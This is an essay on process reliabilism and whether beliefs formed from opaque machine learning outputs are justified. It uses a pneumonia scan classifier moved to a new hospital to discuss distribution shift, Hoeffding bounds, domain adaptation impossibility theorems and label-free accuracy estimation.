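# Process reliabilism and justified belief in the outputs of opaque machine learning systems

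## Reliabilism, opaque models and the question of unmeasured reliability

According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs and there is no defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its classic statement in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), with human capacities such as eyesight, memory and reasoning in mind. Philosophers have since applied it to computer simulations and machine learning. It is attractive for machine learning because it does not require the believer to understand the process, and hardly anyone who acts on a machine learning system's output could follow the steps behind it.

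Developers measure how often a model is right on one set of cases. Other people then use it on different cases in different places, often without anyone there counting its mistakes. Reliabilism is difficult to apply when this happens, because it makes justification depend on how reliable the process is, and nobody knows how reliable the model is on the new cases.

### Justification, truth and knowledge

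The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* defines epistemic justification as the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what this standing consists in. Some tie it to how likely the belief is to be true, and others to whether the person formed the belief responsibly.

A justified belief can be false. Physicists in the late 1700s had excellent grounds for believing Newtonian physics, which Einstein later showed to be wrong. A true belief can also lack justification, as when someone uses a horoscope to pick the winner of a race and happens to be right.

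Goldman's theory explains justification, and knowledge requires more than that. On the traditional account, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples, and most philosophers now think these three conditions are not sufficient. In a standard case of this kind, a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. She has good reason for her belief about the time, but she does not know the time, because her belief is true only by luck. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that users of a machine learning model can similarly have justified and usually true beliefs that are not knowledge, because the model gets its answers from the wrong features.

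### Goldman's theory

Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms like "warranted" or "has good grounds", which already contain the idea of justification. He thought the older proposals he rejected failed because they placed no restriction on what caused the belief. One of them counts a belief as justified if the person is incapable of doubting it. A fanatic's belief in the tenets of his faith meets that condition without being justified, and so may some people's trust in Nixon during the Watergate affair, because the aura of the Presidency may have left them unable to doubt him.

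Goldman looked at what causes beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, and all of them lead to error much of the time. Beliefs that come from ordinary perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning are justified, and most of them are true. He therefore proposed that a person's belief at a given time is justified if her holding it then results from a reliable cognitive process.

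According to reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on the process that actually produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates this with Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but believes the third because he hopes it is true. His third belief is unjustified, even though he could have inferred it from the other two. Similarly, if a doctor diagnoses pneumonia on a hunch without consulting a piece of software, the software doesn't justify her belief, even if it would have given the same diagnosis.

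On this view, justification comes in degrees because reliability does. A belief that one has seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from thirty yards than after a glimpse from far away, because glimpses like that lead to false beliefs more often. Goldman chose not to specify how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. It need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, but surely well over half of the beliefs it produces must be true.

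Reasoning and memory need separate treatment. A flawless argument from false premises can end in a falsehood, and it would be unfair to count that against the reasoning. Goldman therefore distinguished processes that take beliefs as inputs from processes, such as perception, that do not. A process that starts from no beliefs must be reliable outright. A process that starts from beliefs must be *conditionally* reliable, which means that when it is fed true beliefs, enough of the beliefs it yields are true as well:

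P(output belief true | input beliefs true) is high.

The input beliefs must also be justified, so every justified belief can be traced back to reliable processes that took no beliefs as input.

A belief's ancestry can be long, and small error rates add up. If a belief depends on five independent steps that each succeed nine times in ten, all five succeed in only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of cases. Goldman conceded in a note that beliefs at the end of such a series would still be justified under his principles. He replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing the problem. That reply seems a little weak when the series includes a scanner, software and a doctor's reading of a screen.

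A further amendment deals with people who have reason to distrust a process that is in fact reliable. Suppose Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and later developed pseudo-memories of that period. He has every reason to trust his parents, yet he goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Intuitively, his beliefs are unjustified, although a reliable process produced them. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available which, had she used it as well, would have led her to give up the belief. He counted processes such as recalling evidence one already has and thinking through its implications as available, but did not require people to gather new evidence. Later writers have found counterexamples to his wording, but the theory clearly needs some condition of this kind.

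Goldman also left open whether a "tendency" to produce true beliefs is an actual frequency or a propensity. The frequency is the share of true beliefs among all those the process ever produces. The propensity also counts the beliefs the process would produce in realistic circumstances that never occur. He thought the ordinary notion of justification was vague on this point because people normally assume that the two are about the same.

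For software, the actual frequency of correct results can differ from the propensity to produce them. Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic program on forty patients before abandoning it, nobody else ever uses the program, and thirty-nine of the forty results are right. The actual frequency is 97.5 percent. Suppose also that the clinic could easily have seen a slightly different forty patients, for whom the program would have been wrong ten times. The process was then very reliable on a frequency reading but much less reliable on a propensity reading, and the doctors who believed its results were lucky in which patients they saw.

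### Externalism and internalism

Reliabilism is an externalist theory, which means it lets justification depend on facts the believer cannot access. Internalism requires that the believer have access to what justifies the belief. This usually means access by reflection or introspection, though some internalists speak of the believer's mental life as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* formulates internalism in a way that fits both groups, as the view that if two people are internally alike, the same beliefs are justified for them.

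Suppose two doctors have the same training and memories and see the same words on their screens. One uses diagnostic software that is right 95 percent of the time and the other uses software that is right 60 percent of the time, but neither has any idea how accurate the software is. An internalist has to say that their beliefs are equally justified, whereas a reliabilist can hold that only the doctor with the more accurate software is justified.

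Goldman openly accepted this kind of consequence and gave the example of forgotten evidence. A person may have had compelling grounds for a belief years ago but have since forgotten them and be unable to defend it. On his view, memory has still preserved the belief's justification.

### Training, testing and deployment

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. It takes an input, such as a chest scan, and returns an output, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers start with scans whose correct readings they already have, and they set some aside. They use the rest to train the model, with a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to bring its outputs closer to the correct readings. Then they test the finished model on the scans they set aside and count how many it gets right. They use separate scans for the test because a model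 can score well on its training examples by fitting peculiarities that other scans don't share.

Deployment is the use of the model on new cases, where the correct answers are not already known. The *test distribution* is the population of cases from which the test data came, and the *deployment distribution* is the population of cases the model is used on. Any difference between the two is *distribution shift*. Reliabilists care most about *deployment reliability*, the share of a model's outputs that are true on the deployment distribution. The test measures the share that are true on the test distribution, which matches deployment reliability only if the shift doesn't change how often the model is right.

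Medical data can shift in many ways between hospitals. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* lists differences in patients, disease prevalence, scanners and imaging methods. These differences are especially harmful when a model has learned to rely on features unrelated to the disease. Vandenburgh, drawing on work by DeGrave and colleagues, describes a hospital that trains a Covid detector on negative scans from one public source and positive scans from another. The model performs extremely well in testing, but partly because it uses features that distinguish the two sources, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Those features are of little use once all the scans come from the hospital's own patients.

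### Opacity

Following the model's steps would be one way to catch such a fault, but nobody can do this with most modern models. Paul Humphreys (2009) gave the usual definition of this problem in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group of people to reproduce.

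The definition makes opacity relative to a person. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish lacking access to the steps from being unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. A programmer who understands her hardware can account for everything that happens when a short program prints "hello world", so that program is not opaque to her. The user of a commercial diagnostic system generally has no access to its workings. Its engineers may have access to every number in the model and still be unable to survey the calculations that use them.

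*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends Humphreys's point from simulations to machine learning, and to deep neural networks in particular. Humphreys later wrote of their "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that such a network may represent its input through features that have no clear meaning for experts in the field, so nobody can tell how the model accounts for what it predicts. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process is opaque too, even with full access to the learning mechanism.

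Humphreys mentions that long before neural networks, philosophers argued about whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between input and output to know that the display represents something real. Reliabilists hold that the user can have a justified belief without knowing this. That is why the theory appeals to people who want to defend the use of opaque models. Durán and Formanek start from it in their computational reliabilism, where they judge a computational process reliable by indicators that do not require seeing inside the algorithm.

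Opacity and unmeasured reliability are separate problems. A laboratory could test an opaque model on a hundred thousand local cases and know its error rate very well, while a three-line rule that anyone can read may never have been tested on a real patient. The hard case for reliabilism is a model that is both opaque and unmeasured where people use it, since nobody there can estimate its reliability from its workings or its results.

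### A scan reader at a new hospital

Suppose a classifier labels each chest scan "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its developers tested it at one hospital, the test hospital, on scans they had held back from training, and it did very well. A different hospital, the new hospital, then bought it. A doctor there sees "pneumonia" on the screen and comes to believe that her patient has pneumonia. No one at the new hospital has checked whether the classifier's labels are correct, for instance by comparing them with later diagnoses.

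Vandenburgh uses "trust" in a thin sense, in which trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient for belief. The doctor trusts the classifier in this sense, since she accepts its output as true. A doctor who weighs the output as one consideration among several does not.

Many philosophers use "trust" to mean more than reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) analyses trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. This factor explains why a patient may feel betrayed by a physician who neglects her interests, while a driver whose car will not start has no reason to feel betrayed by the car. Whether software could ever merit this kind of trust is disputed, but a doctor's justification for believing the software's output does not depend on the answer.

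Durán and Pozzi also distinguish trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever or whatever she trusts. Their example is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her even though she was not trustworthy, and they lacked the information that would have changed their minds.

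According to plain reliabilism, the doctor's belief is justified if the classifier is reliable at the new hospital and she has no defeater, even though nobody has measured its reliability there. If the classifier is unreliable there, her belief is unjustified, despite the classifier's excellent score at the test hospital. Vandenburgh likewise notes that justification depends on how reliable the model is where people deploy it, and that this reliability is often lower than the model's accuracy in testing.

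Reliabilists would not find this strange. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Goldman later compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine: if a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck. This holds even if nobody keeps a record of the cups. But the comparison assumes that the machine's conditions stay the same. If the machine is moved to a town with much harder water, its past cups are a poorer guide to future ones, and the classifier has also been moved to different conditions.

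Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, made an early study of how much a model's performance changes on scans from a new institution, using 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. More recent results vary a good deal. *NeuroPlast* reports on a chest X-ray model that was trained on children's scans from Guangzhou and then tested, without retraining, on a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 79.5 percent. The model still caught 99.4 percent of the pneumonia cases, but it also flagged about four in ten of the normal scans.

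The loss was far smaller in *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection*, where a model trained on one chest X-ray collection scored 74.8 percent on a second collection, against 77.5 percent for a model trained on that second collection. Comparing two models on the same scans is not quite the same as testing one model in a new place, but the change of source plainly did little harm. The doctor cannot tell from the test hospital's score which of these cases hers resembles.

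The plain answer holds even if belief-forming processes are confined to events within the believer's nervous system, which excludes the classifier. Goldman adopted this restriction, "with some hesitation", because he thought justification reflects how well a person handles the input that reaches her. Under the restriction, the relevant process is the doctor's inference from her belief that the screen shows "pneumonia" to the belief that the patient has pneumonia. Because this inference starts from a belief, it is assessed by its conditional reliability, meaning how often the patient's condition is as the screen shows, given that she has read the screen correctly. If she accepts every output, that proportion is the classifier's deployment reliability.

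A bolder solution builds on Sanford Goldberg's work on testimony. Goldberg argues that the epistemic standing of a belief formed on another person's word depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed it, so the relevant process extends beyond the listener's mind. Applying this to software is a further step, since software is not accountable for its outputs as a speaker is. On either approach, the classifier's performance at the new hospital bears on whether the doctor's belief is justified.

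### Justified, known to be justified, responsible

Three questions about the doctor are easy to confuse: whether her belief is justified, whether anyone can know that it is, and whether she is acting responsibly in relying on the classifier. Reliabilism answers the first directly, but only conditionally. Her belief is justified if reliability in deployment is high enough and nothing defeats the belief.

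To know that the belief is justified, someone needs grounds for thinking that the condition holds. Goldman did not claim to provide any, and wrote that a person "can have justified belief without knowing that it is justified". This matters little for eyesight, because people spend their lives learning how far to trust it, but nobody has learned how far to trust the classifier at the new hospital. Goldman also observed that people *call* a belief justified when they believe the process behind it is reliable, and that they may be mistaken about the process. Two colleagues who both accept reliabilism but have different hunches about the classifier's reliability will therefore disagree about whether the doctor's belief is justified, and agreeing on the theory does not help them settle it.

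Whether the doctor believes responsibly is a separate question from whether her belief is justified on the reliabilist view. Suppose the managers of the new hospital falsely tell her that staff have validated the classifier on local patients. The classifier performs badly on those patients, but she has no reason to suspect this or to doubt the managers. She is blameless, yet on the reliabilist view her belief is unjustified. Many externalists would say that she has an excuse, which shields her from blame without making her belief justified. Now suppose the classifier is reliable, but the doctor has never wondered whether anyone tested it and would have believed it just as readily if it were worthless. The plain reliabilist answer counts her belief as justified, though it would be odd to call her careful.

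Some internalists reject the separation, arguing that a person who believes blamelessly has met her duties as a believer, and that a belief that meets those duties is justified. On their view, the deceived doctor's belief is justified whatever the classifier's error rate.

The doctor also shares the responsibility with others. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which concerns people subject to decisions based on opaque models, defends a division of labour. Most of these people lack the statistical and computational skill to evaluate a model, so experts have to produce the warrant for its reliability through documentation, validation, auditing and monitoring after deployment. Everyone else is entitled to an assurance that the warrant exists and is good enough. A doctor is not the subject of the decision, but she usually has no more means of auditing the software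 than her patient does. At the new hospital nobody has done the experts' work, so nobody can honestly give her that assurance, even if the classifier is right 99% of the time.

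## What a test score shows when conditions change

Staff at the new hospital could measure the classifier's reliability there by taking a thousand of their own scans, finding out which of the patients really had pneumonia, and counting the classifier's mistakes. But nobody can work out its reliability there from the earlier test results and unlabelled scans (scans without a recorded correct reading) without also assuming something about how the two hospitals differ.

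Some notation makes this exact. Let x be a scan, y its correct reading and f(x) the classifier's label for it. The test distribution, P, and the deployment distribution, Q, are both distributions over pairs (x, y), so they cover which scans turn up and also what those scans turn out to mean. Then

A(P) = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P

A(Q) = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from Q

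and A(Q) is deployment reliability. The test score is a third number, the share of correct labels among the particular scans the developers happened to test.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose the developers draw n scans independently from P and make no use of them in building the classifier. Each scan counts as 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not, so the score S is an average of n independent quantities whose mean is A(P). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its mean:

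Pr(|S − A(P)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive number s, the score S exceeds A(P) by at least ε exactly when exp(s·n·(S − A(P))) is at least exp(s·n·ε). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the scans are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of n factors, one per scan, and for quantities between 0 and 1 each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest when s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for a score that falls short by at least ε, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

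With 1,000 scans, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000), or about 0.043. So there is at least a 95 percent chance that the score will land within 4.3 points of the true accuracy on P. If the score is 0.944, the interval runs from 0.901 to 0.987. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it holds at every level of accuracy. For a classifier that is right about 94 percent of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only 1.4 points.

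Nothing in the proof depends on how f works, so the guarantee covers opaque models too.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan stress in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a guarantee of this kind holds only before the developers draw the sample. The sample they draw may be unrepresentative, which would make the score misleading. Their belief about the test hospital is still justified on the reliabilist view, because running such a test and then believing that the accuracy on P is within 4.3 points of the score is a belief-forming process that produces true beliefs at least 95 percent of the time.

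A thousand scans from 150 patients are not a thousand independent cases. Hospitals may also have confirmed readings only for selected patients, such as those whose doctors ordered a follow-up. If so, the test scans are not a random sample even of the test hospital's scans. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies evaluation when outcomes are visible only for selected cases in the source population and for no cases in the target population.

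Reusing the test set also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a hundred classifiers guess at random on the same 1,000 scans, half of which show pneumonia. Each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, but the best of them will typically score about 54 by luck, so a developer who picks that one and reports its score overstates its accuracy. If she fixes the list of candidates in advance, she can correct for this by widening the margin, to about 6.4 points for a hundred candidates. The correction fails if she keeps adjusting the model in response to its score, because each new candidate then depends on chance features of the test set. Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set is good for one use. Developers therefore face a trade-off, since they can't train on the scans they save for testing.

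Theoretical guarantees let developers estimate accuracy from the training data itself, but only when the training procedure searches a limited class of functions. Deep learning generally searches classes so rich that the guarantees are uninformative. Developers of deep networks therefore rely almost entirely on the held-out test to estimate accuracy.

### When the mix of patients changes

The classifier's test score is an average over different kinds of patient. Suppose that 80 percent of the scans at the test hospital come from ordinary wards, where the classifier is right 98 percent of the time, and 20 percent from intensive care, where it is right 80 percent of the time. Then

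A(P) = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.944

The new hospital treats sicker people. Only 30 percent of its scans come from wards and 70 percent from intensive care. If the classifier is as good on each group as before,

A(Q) = 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.854

The classifier is wrong on 14.6 percent of scans instead of 5.6 percent, although it hasn't changed. This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability that a particular reading is correct for a given input stays the same.

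Under covariate shift, the new hospital can calculate its own accuracy from the old test results by *reweighting* them. Each test scan counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is at the new hospital than at the old one. A ward scan gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and an intensive-care scan a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted share of correct labels is then 0.854. In general,

A(Q) = the average over P of [q(x)/p(x)] × [1 if f(x) = y, otherwise 0]

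where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the input x at the two hospitals. The formula uses correct readings from the test hospital only. From the new hospital it needs just the inputs, which are plentiful.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it gives more weight to scans that were rare in testing. If the test set had 800 ward scans and 200 from intensive care, the margin of error grows from about 1.4 points to about 3.9. The formula also fails if some inputs at the new hospital never occur at the old one, since p(x) is then zero and no weight can compensate. Two groups may also be too coarse. If intensive-care patients are sicker at the new hospital than at the old one, the 80 percent figure won't apply there, and the weights have to account for severity as well.

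A worse problem arises when the scans themselves come to mean something different. Suppose many intensive-care patients at the new hospital have heart failure, which can fill the lungs with fluid. A haze that usually meant pneumonia at the test hospital now often means fluid, and the classifier's accuracy in intensive care drops to 0.55. Then

A(Q) = 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.679

Reweighting still gives 0.854, because the patient shares and the old test results have not changed. The estimate is now 17.5 points too high, and this error cannot be detected from the scans alone.

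### Other kinds of shift

In *label shift*, the proportion of patients with pneumonia changes, but patients with pneumonia produce the same range of scans as before, and so do patients without it. The right weight for each diagnosis is then its frequency under the new conditions divided by its frequency under the old ones, q(y)/p(y). *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) also describes a mixed case, *sparse joint shift*, in which the labels and a few features may change together while the remaining features keep the same relation to them.

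An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of shift gets the wrong answer even from good data. A crude classifier, for example, might report pneumonia whenever a scan is hazy. At the test hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Scans are hazy for 80 of those 100 patients and for 90 of the other 900, so the classifier is right 89 percent of the time. At the new hospital, 45 percent of scans are hazy, and nothing else is known.

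If this is covariate shift, a hazy scan still means pneumonia 80 times in 170 and a clear one still means no pneumonia 810 times in 830, so the accuracy is about 75 percent. If it is label shift, 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of the others still have hazy scans. Half of the hospital's patients must then have pneumonia to account for the number of hazy scans, and the accuracy is 85 percent. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions. Using bell curves instead of hazy scans, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one of these kinds of shift gets it wrong under the other.

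Choosing the wrong adjustment can be worse than making none. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They simulated two events that look much alike in the data. In one, users really became less active. In the other, a step that looks up their activity failed for half of the records and filled in zeros. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, a method that pairs each new record with an old labelled one on the assumption that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure of performance between 0 and 1.

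| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was nearly perfect when the users had changed. When the records had failed, it treated active users with false zeros as inactive and did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both had happened, assuming no change did better than either method.

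In a real service, engineers can sometimes tell these cases apart by inspecting the data pipeline to find out where the shift came from. The shifted data don't contain that information.

Deployment can also cause a shift. Grote and colleagues call this performativity, and give the example of epidemiological models that inform lockdown decisions and so alter the epidemic they predict. The same could happen at the new hospital if doctors started ordering scans for milder cases because the classifier made scans quick to read. Q would then depend partly on how people used the classifier, so no test before deployment could have sampled from Q.

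### Two worlds with the same data

The difficulty is deeper than choosing between known kinds of shift. Suppose 60 percent of the new hospital's scans are of familiar kinds, and the classifier is right on 94.4 percent of those. The other 40 percent come from a kind of patient the developers never tested it on, such as young children. Now consider two possibilities.

In the first world, the classifier mislabels every child, so its accuracy at the new hospital is 0.6 × 0.944 + 0.4 × 0, or about 0.57. In the second, it labels every child correctly, so its accuracy there is 0.6 × 0.944 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.97.

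The test results are the same in both worlds, since no child was in the test set. The new hospital's scans are also the same, because the worlds differ only in which children have pneumonia. The classifier is a fixed function, so it gives those scans the same labels and confidence scores. Any method that estimates accuracy from the test results, the scans and the classifier's outputs must therefore give the same estimate in both worlds. The true accuracies are 40 points apart, so the estimate is off by at least 20 points in one of the worlds. Adding any number of unlabelled scans would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

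As far as anyone can check, covariate shift holds in both worlds. It requires that a given scan have the same relation to the correct diagnosis at both hospitals, but the test hospital had no children's scans, so there is nothing to compare the new ones with.

The problem remains even if we set aside the extreme worlds as absurd. Nobody expects a classifier to be wrong about every child, and if it were, the hospital could reverse its answers. But if its accuracy on children could be anything from 50 to 95 percent, its overall accuracy could still be anything from about 77 to 95 percent. Medical knowledge, such as how similar pneumonia looks in children and adults, rules out the extreme worlds. The hospital may be entitled to rely on that knowledge. The argument shows only that the hospital needs it and that data of this kind cannot replace it.

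The argument also allows useful bounds on accuracy. If unfamiliar scans make up a share u of the total, accuracy lies between (1 − u) × 0.944 and that figure plus u. With 10 percent unfamiliar scans, the range is about 0.85 to 0.95, which is enough for a hospital that needs only 80 percent accuracy, however the system performs on the children's scans. These bounds assume that familiar scans kept their meaning. Without that assumption, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

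The doctors in the two worlds have the same scans and the same test report, and neither could determine by analyzing them whether plain reliabilism counts her belief as justified.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves general results of this kind. It examines when a learning algorithm can use labelled examples from one population and unlabelled examples from another to find a rule that works well on the second. In its simplest example, the first population consists of odd multiples of a tiny number, all labelled 0, and the second consists of even multiples, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both, so covariate shift holds trivially. The points are so finely interleaved that the two distributions look almost identical over any interval, yet a rule that is perfect on the first population can be wrong on nearly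 all of the second.

The theorems extend this to every learning algorithm. The proofs use two labellings of the second population that both fit everything the algorithm sees but give opposite labels to the rest of that population. Whatever rule the algorithm picks, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Covariate shift together with very similar inputs in the two populations does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift together with the existence of a simple rule that does well on both.

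A rule will have similar error rates on two populations if their inputs are similar and some single rule has low error on both. The gap between the error rates can't exceed the distance between the inputs plus the combined error of the best shared rule. Analysts can estimate the distance from unlabelled data, but they can't calculate the combined error without labels from the second population, which the new hospital lacks.

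Ben-David and colleagues also give two tasks in which the learner has the same data available but reweighting the training examples has opposite effects. In one task, reweighting takes the learner from getting everything wrong on the new population to getting everything right, and in the other it does the reverse.

Requiring the original and new populations to overlap helps with this problem in principle but not in practice. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. For chest scans that space is enormous, and no two patients produce the same image. However, most of the required examples can be unlabelled ones from the new population.

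All of this concerns learning a new rule, whereas the new hospital wants to know how good an existing one is. Garg and colleagues proved that this is in general no easier. An analyst who has complete knowledge of the labelled test distribution and of the distribution of deployment inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment if and only if her assumptions about the shift allow exactly one relationship between the deployment inputs and their labels.

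Someone who knows how inputs relate to labels can calculate any classifier's accuracy. She also needs this knowledge to find the accuracy of every classifier. Suppose her evidence leaves open two possible relations between inputs and labels. Some classifier answers "no" wherever the first relation makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "yes" wherever the first makes "yes" less likely. This classifier is wrong more often under the first relation than under the second, so her evidence doesn't determine its accuracy. A method that could find the accuracy of every classifier would therefore have to determine the correct labels well enough to build the best possible classifier.

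The theorem is about methods that must work for every classifier. For a particular classifier, the remaining possibilities may all give the same accuracy, or differ by a point or two, which is too little to matter. So the theorem doesn't rule out good estimates in practice, and researchers have produced quite a few.

### How well estimates without labels do

Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each label, and the average of these confidences is the simplest estimate of accuracy. It tends to be too high, because neural networks are usually overconfident. Garg and colleagues instead use a confidence threshold. If the classifier is wrong on 5.6 percent of test scans, they set the threshold so that 5.6 percent of those scans fall below it. The share of the new hospital's scans that fall below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate there. The method works if the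 link between low confidence and error also holds at the new hospital.

On most of the image and text benchmarks, the estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 points on average. The better version of the method had average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points on benchmarks where the new images showed subgroups missing from training, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a familiar category. This is the situation of the children in the two worlds, where the theory predicts trouble.

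Methods have improved since 2022, but unevenly. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared nine earlier methods with their own, FRAP, on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. FRAP checks the model's predictions against those of a second model trained on a much broader range of images. Its average error was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, 12.30 for average confidence and 13.76 for a form of reweighting. But on shifted images of handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 1.97 points and FRAP by 12.42. No method was best in every case, as one would expect from the theory.

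The researchers added a second model because a model's own outputs are poor evidence about its mistakes after a shift. Two copies trained on the same data may agree more and more while both are wrong. Still, when the researchers replaced the second model with random predictions, the average error rose only to 8.10 points. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that the second model contributes less than one would hope and that much of the accuracy comes from the original model's confidence.

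The best results for medical images come with explicit conditions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each diagnosis. In tests on everyday photographs and on skin lesions from seven outside collections, it cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.86 to 3.09 points. MOVAL is designed for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site that leave the relation between scans and diagnoses largely intact. Users must check that the patients are similar and that doctors apply the diagnostic labels in the same way. For more severe shifts, the researchers recommend checking a small labelled sample. In one photograph test where only the two rarest classes appeared, accuracy estimates were still about 22 points off after confidence was adjusted by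 class.

Accuracy is also the easiest figure to estimate. MOVAL's average error was 15.84 points for sensitivity (the share of cases of a condition that the model catches) and 24.10 points for precision (the share of its reports of a condition that are correct). A doctor whose model reports pneumonia would presumably want to know the precision.

If a model does well in most scenarios and badly in a few, an estimator that always predicts good performance has a small average error but misses every failure. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) corrects for this by grouping scenarios into bands by their true error rate, averaging the estimation error within each band, and giving the bands equal weight. The results above don't include this correction.

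Some researchers rank models without estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for use at another hospital without labels from that hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only one adjacent pair was in the wrong order. Such a ranking helps a hospital choose which model to buy, but the best of the six may still perform poorly.

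Another approach is to simulate the shift. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) alters labelled chest X-rays to imitate a different scanner or patient group. The resulting changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional predictor. The effects of changing the scanner were easier to predict than the effects of changing patient demographics. The method can test only for differences that someone has thought to simulate.

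*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a language model's accuracy from how consistent its answers are. The predictions were off by 3.0 points on average and 13.1 at worst. But the researchers first fitted the relationship on eleven other models with known accuracy on the same questions, so they needed labels for those questions.

The average errors of three to seven points are test scores for the estimators on the shifts their designers tried, and the shift at the new hospital may be unlike any of those. The 4.3-point margin from a held-out test is a different kind of figure. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any classifier and any distribution, as long as the sample comes from that distribution.

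### Unmeasurable, unmeasured and not yet measured

"Unmeasured reliability" can therefore describe different situations. The impossibility results apply when an analyst has only labelled test data and unlabelled deployment inputs. Even in principle, she cannot determine the system's reliability in deployment from these data without making assumptions or obtaining new labels.

The new hospital lacks labels because nobody has collected them. If staff confirmed the correct readings of 1,000 randomly chosen scans, they could use Hoeffding's inequality to get the same 4.3-point margin for Q that the developers have for P, without assuming anything about how the hospitals differ. The sample would include children in about the same proportion as in the hospital's scans. Confirming the readings would be a large but ordinary expense.

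In other cases, the outcome is known only some time after the prediction. Leest and colleagues give the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a disputed charge, and loans, which may default months after the decision to lend. A lender can measure its model's reliability on last year's applicants but not yet on this year's, and the economy may have changed in between. Some outcomes are never recorded, as when a patient goes home and no one follows up.

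When labels arrive late, a reliabilist can use them to tell whether a loan officer's beliefs about last year's applicants were justified when she formed them.

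## Arguing from past success to future reliability

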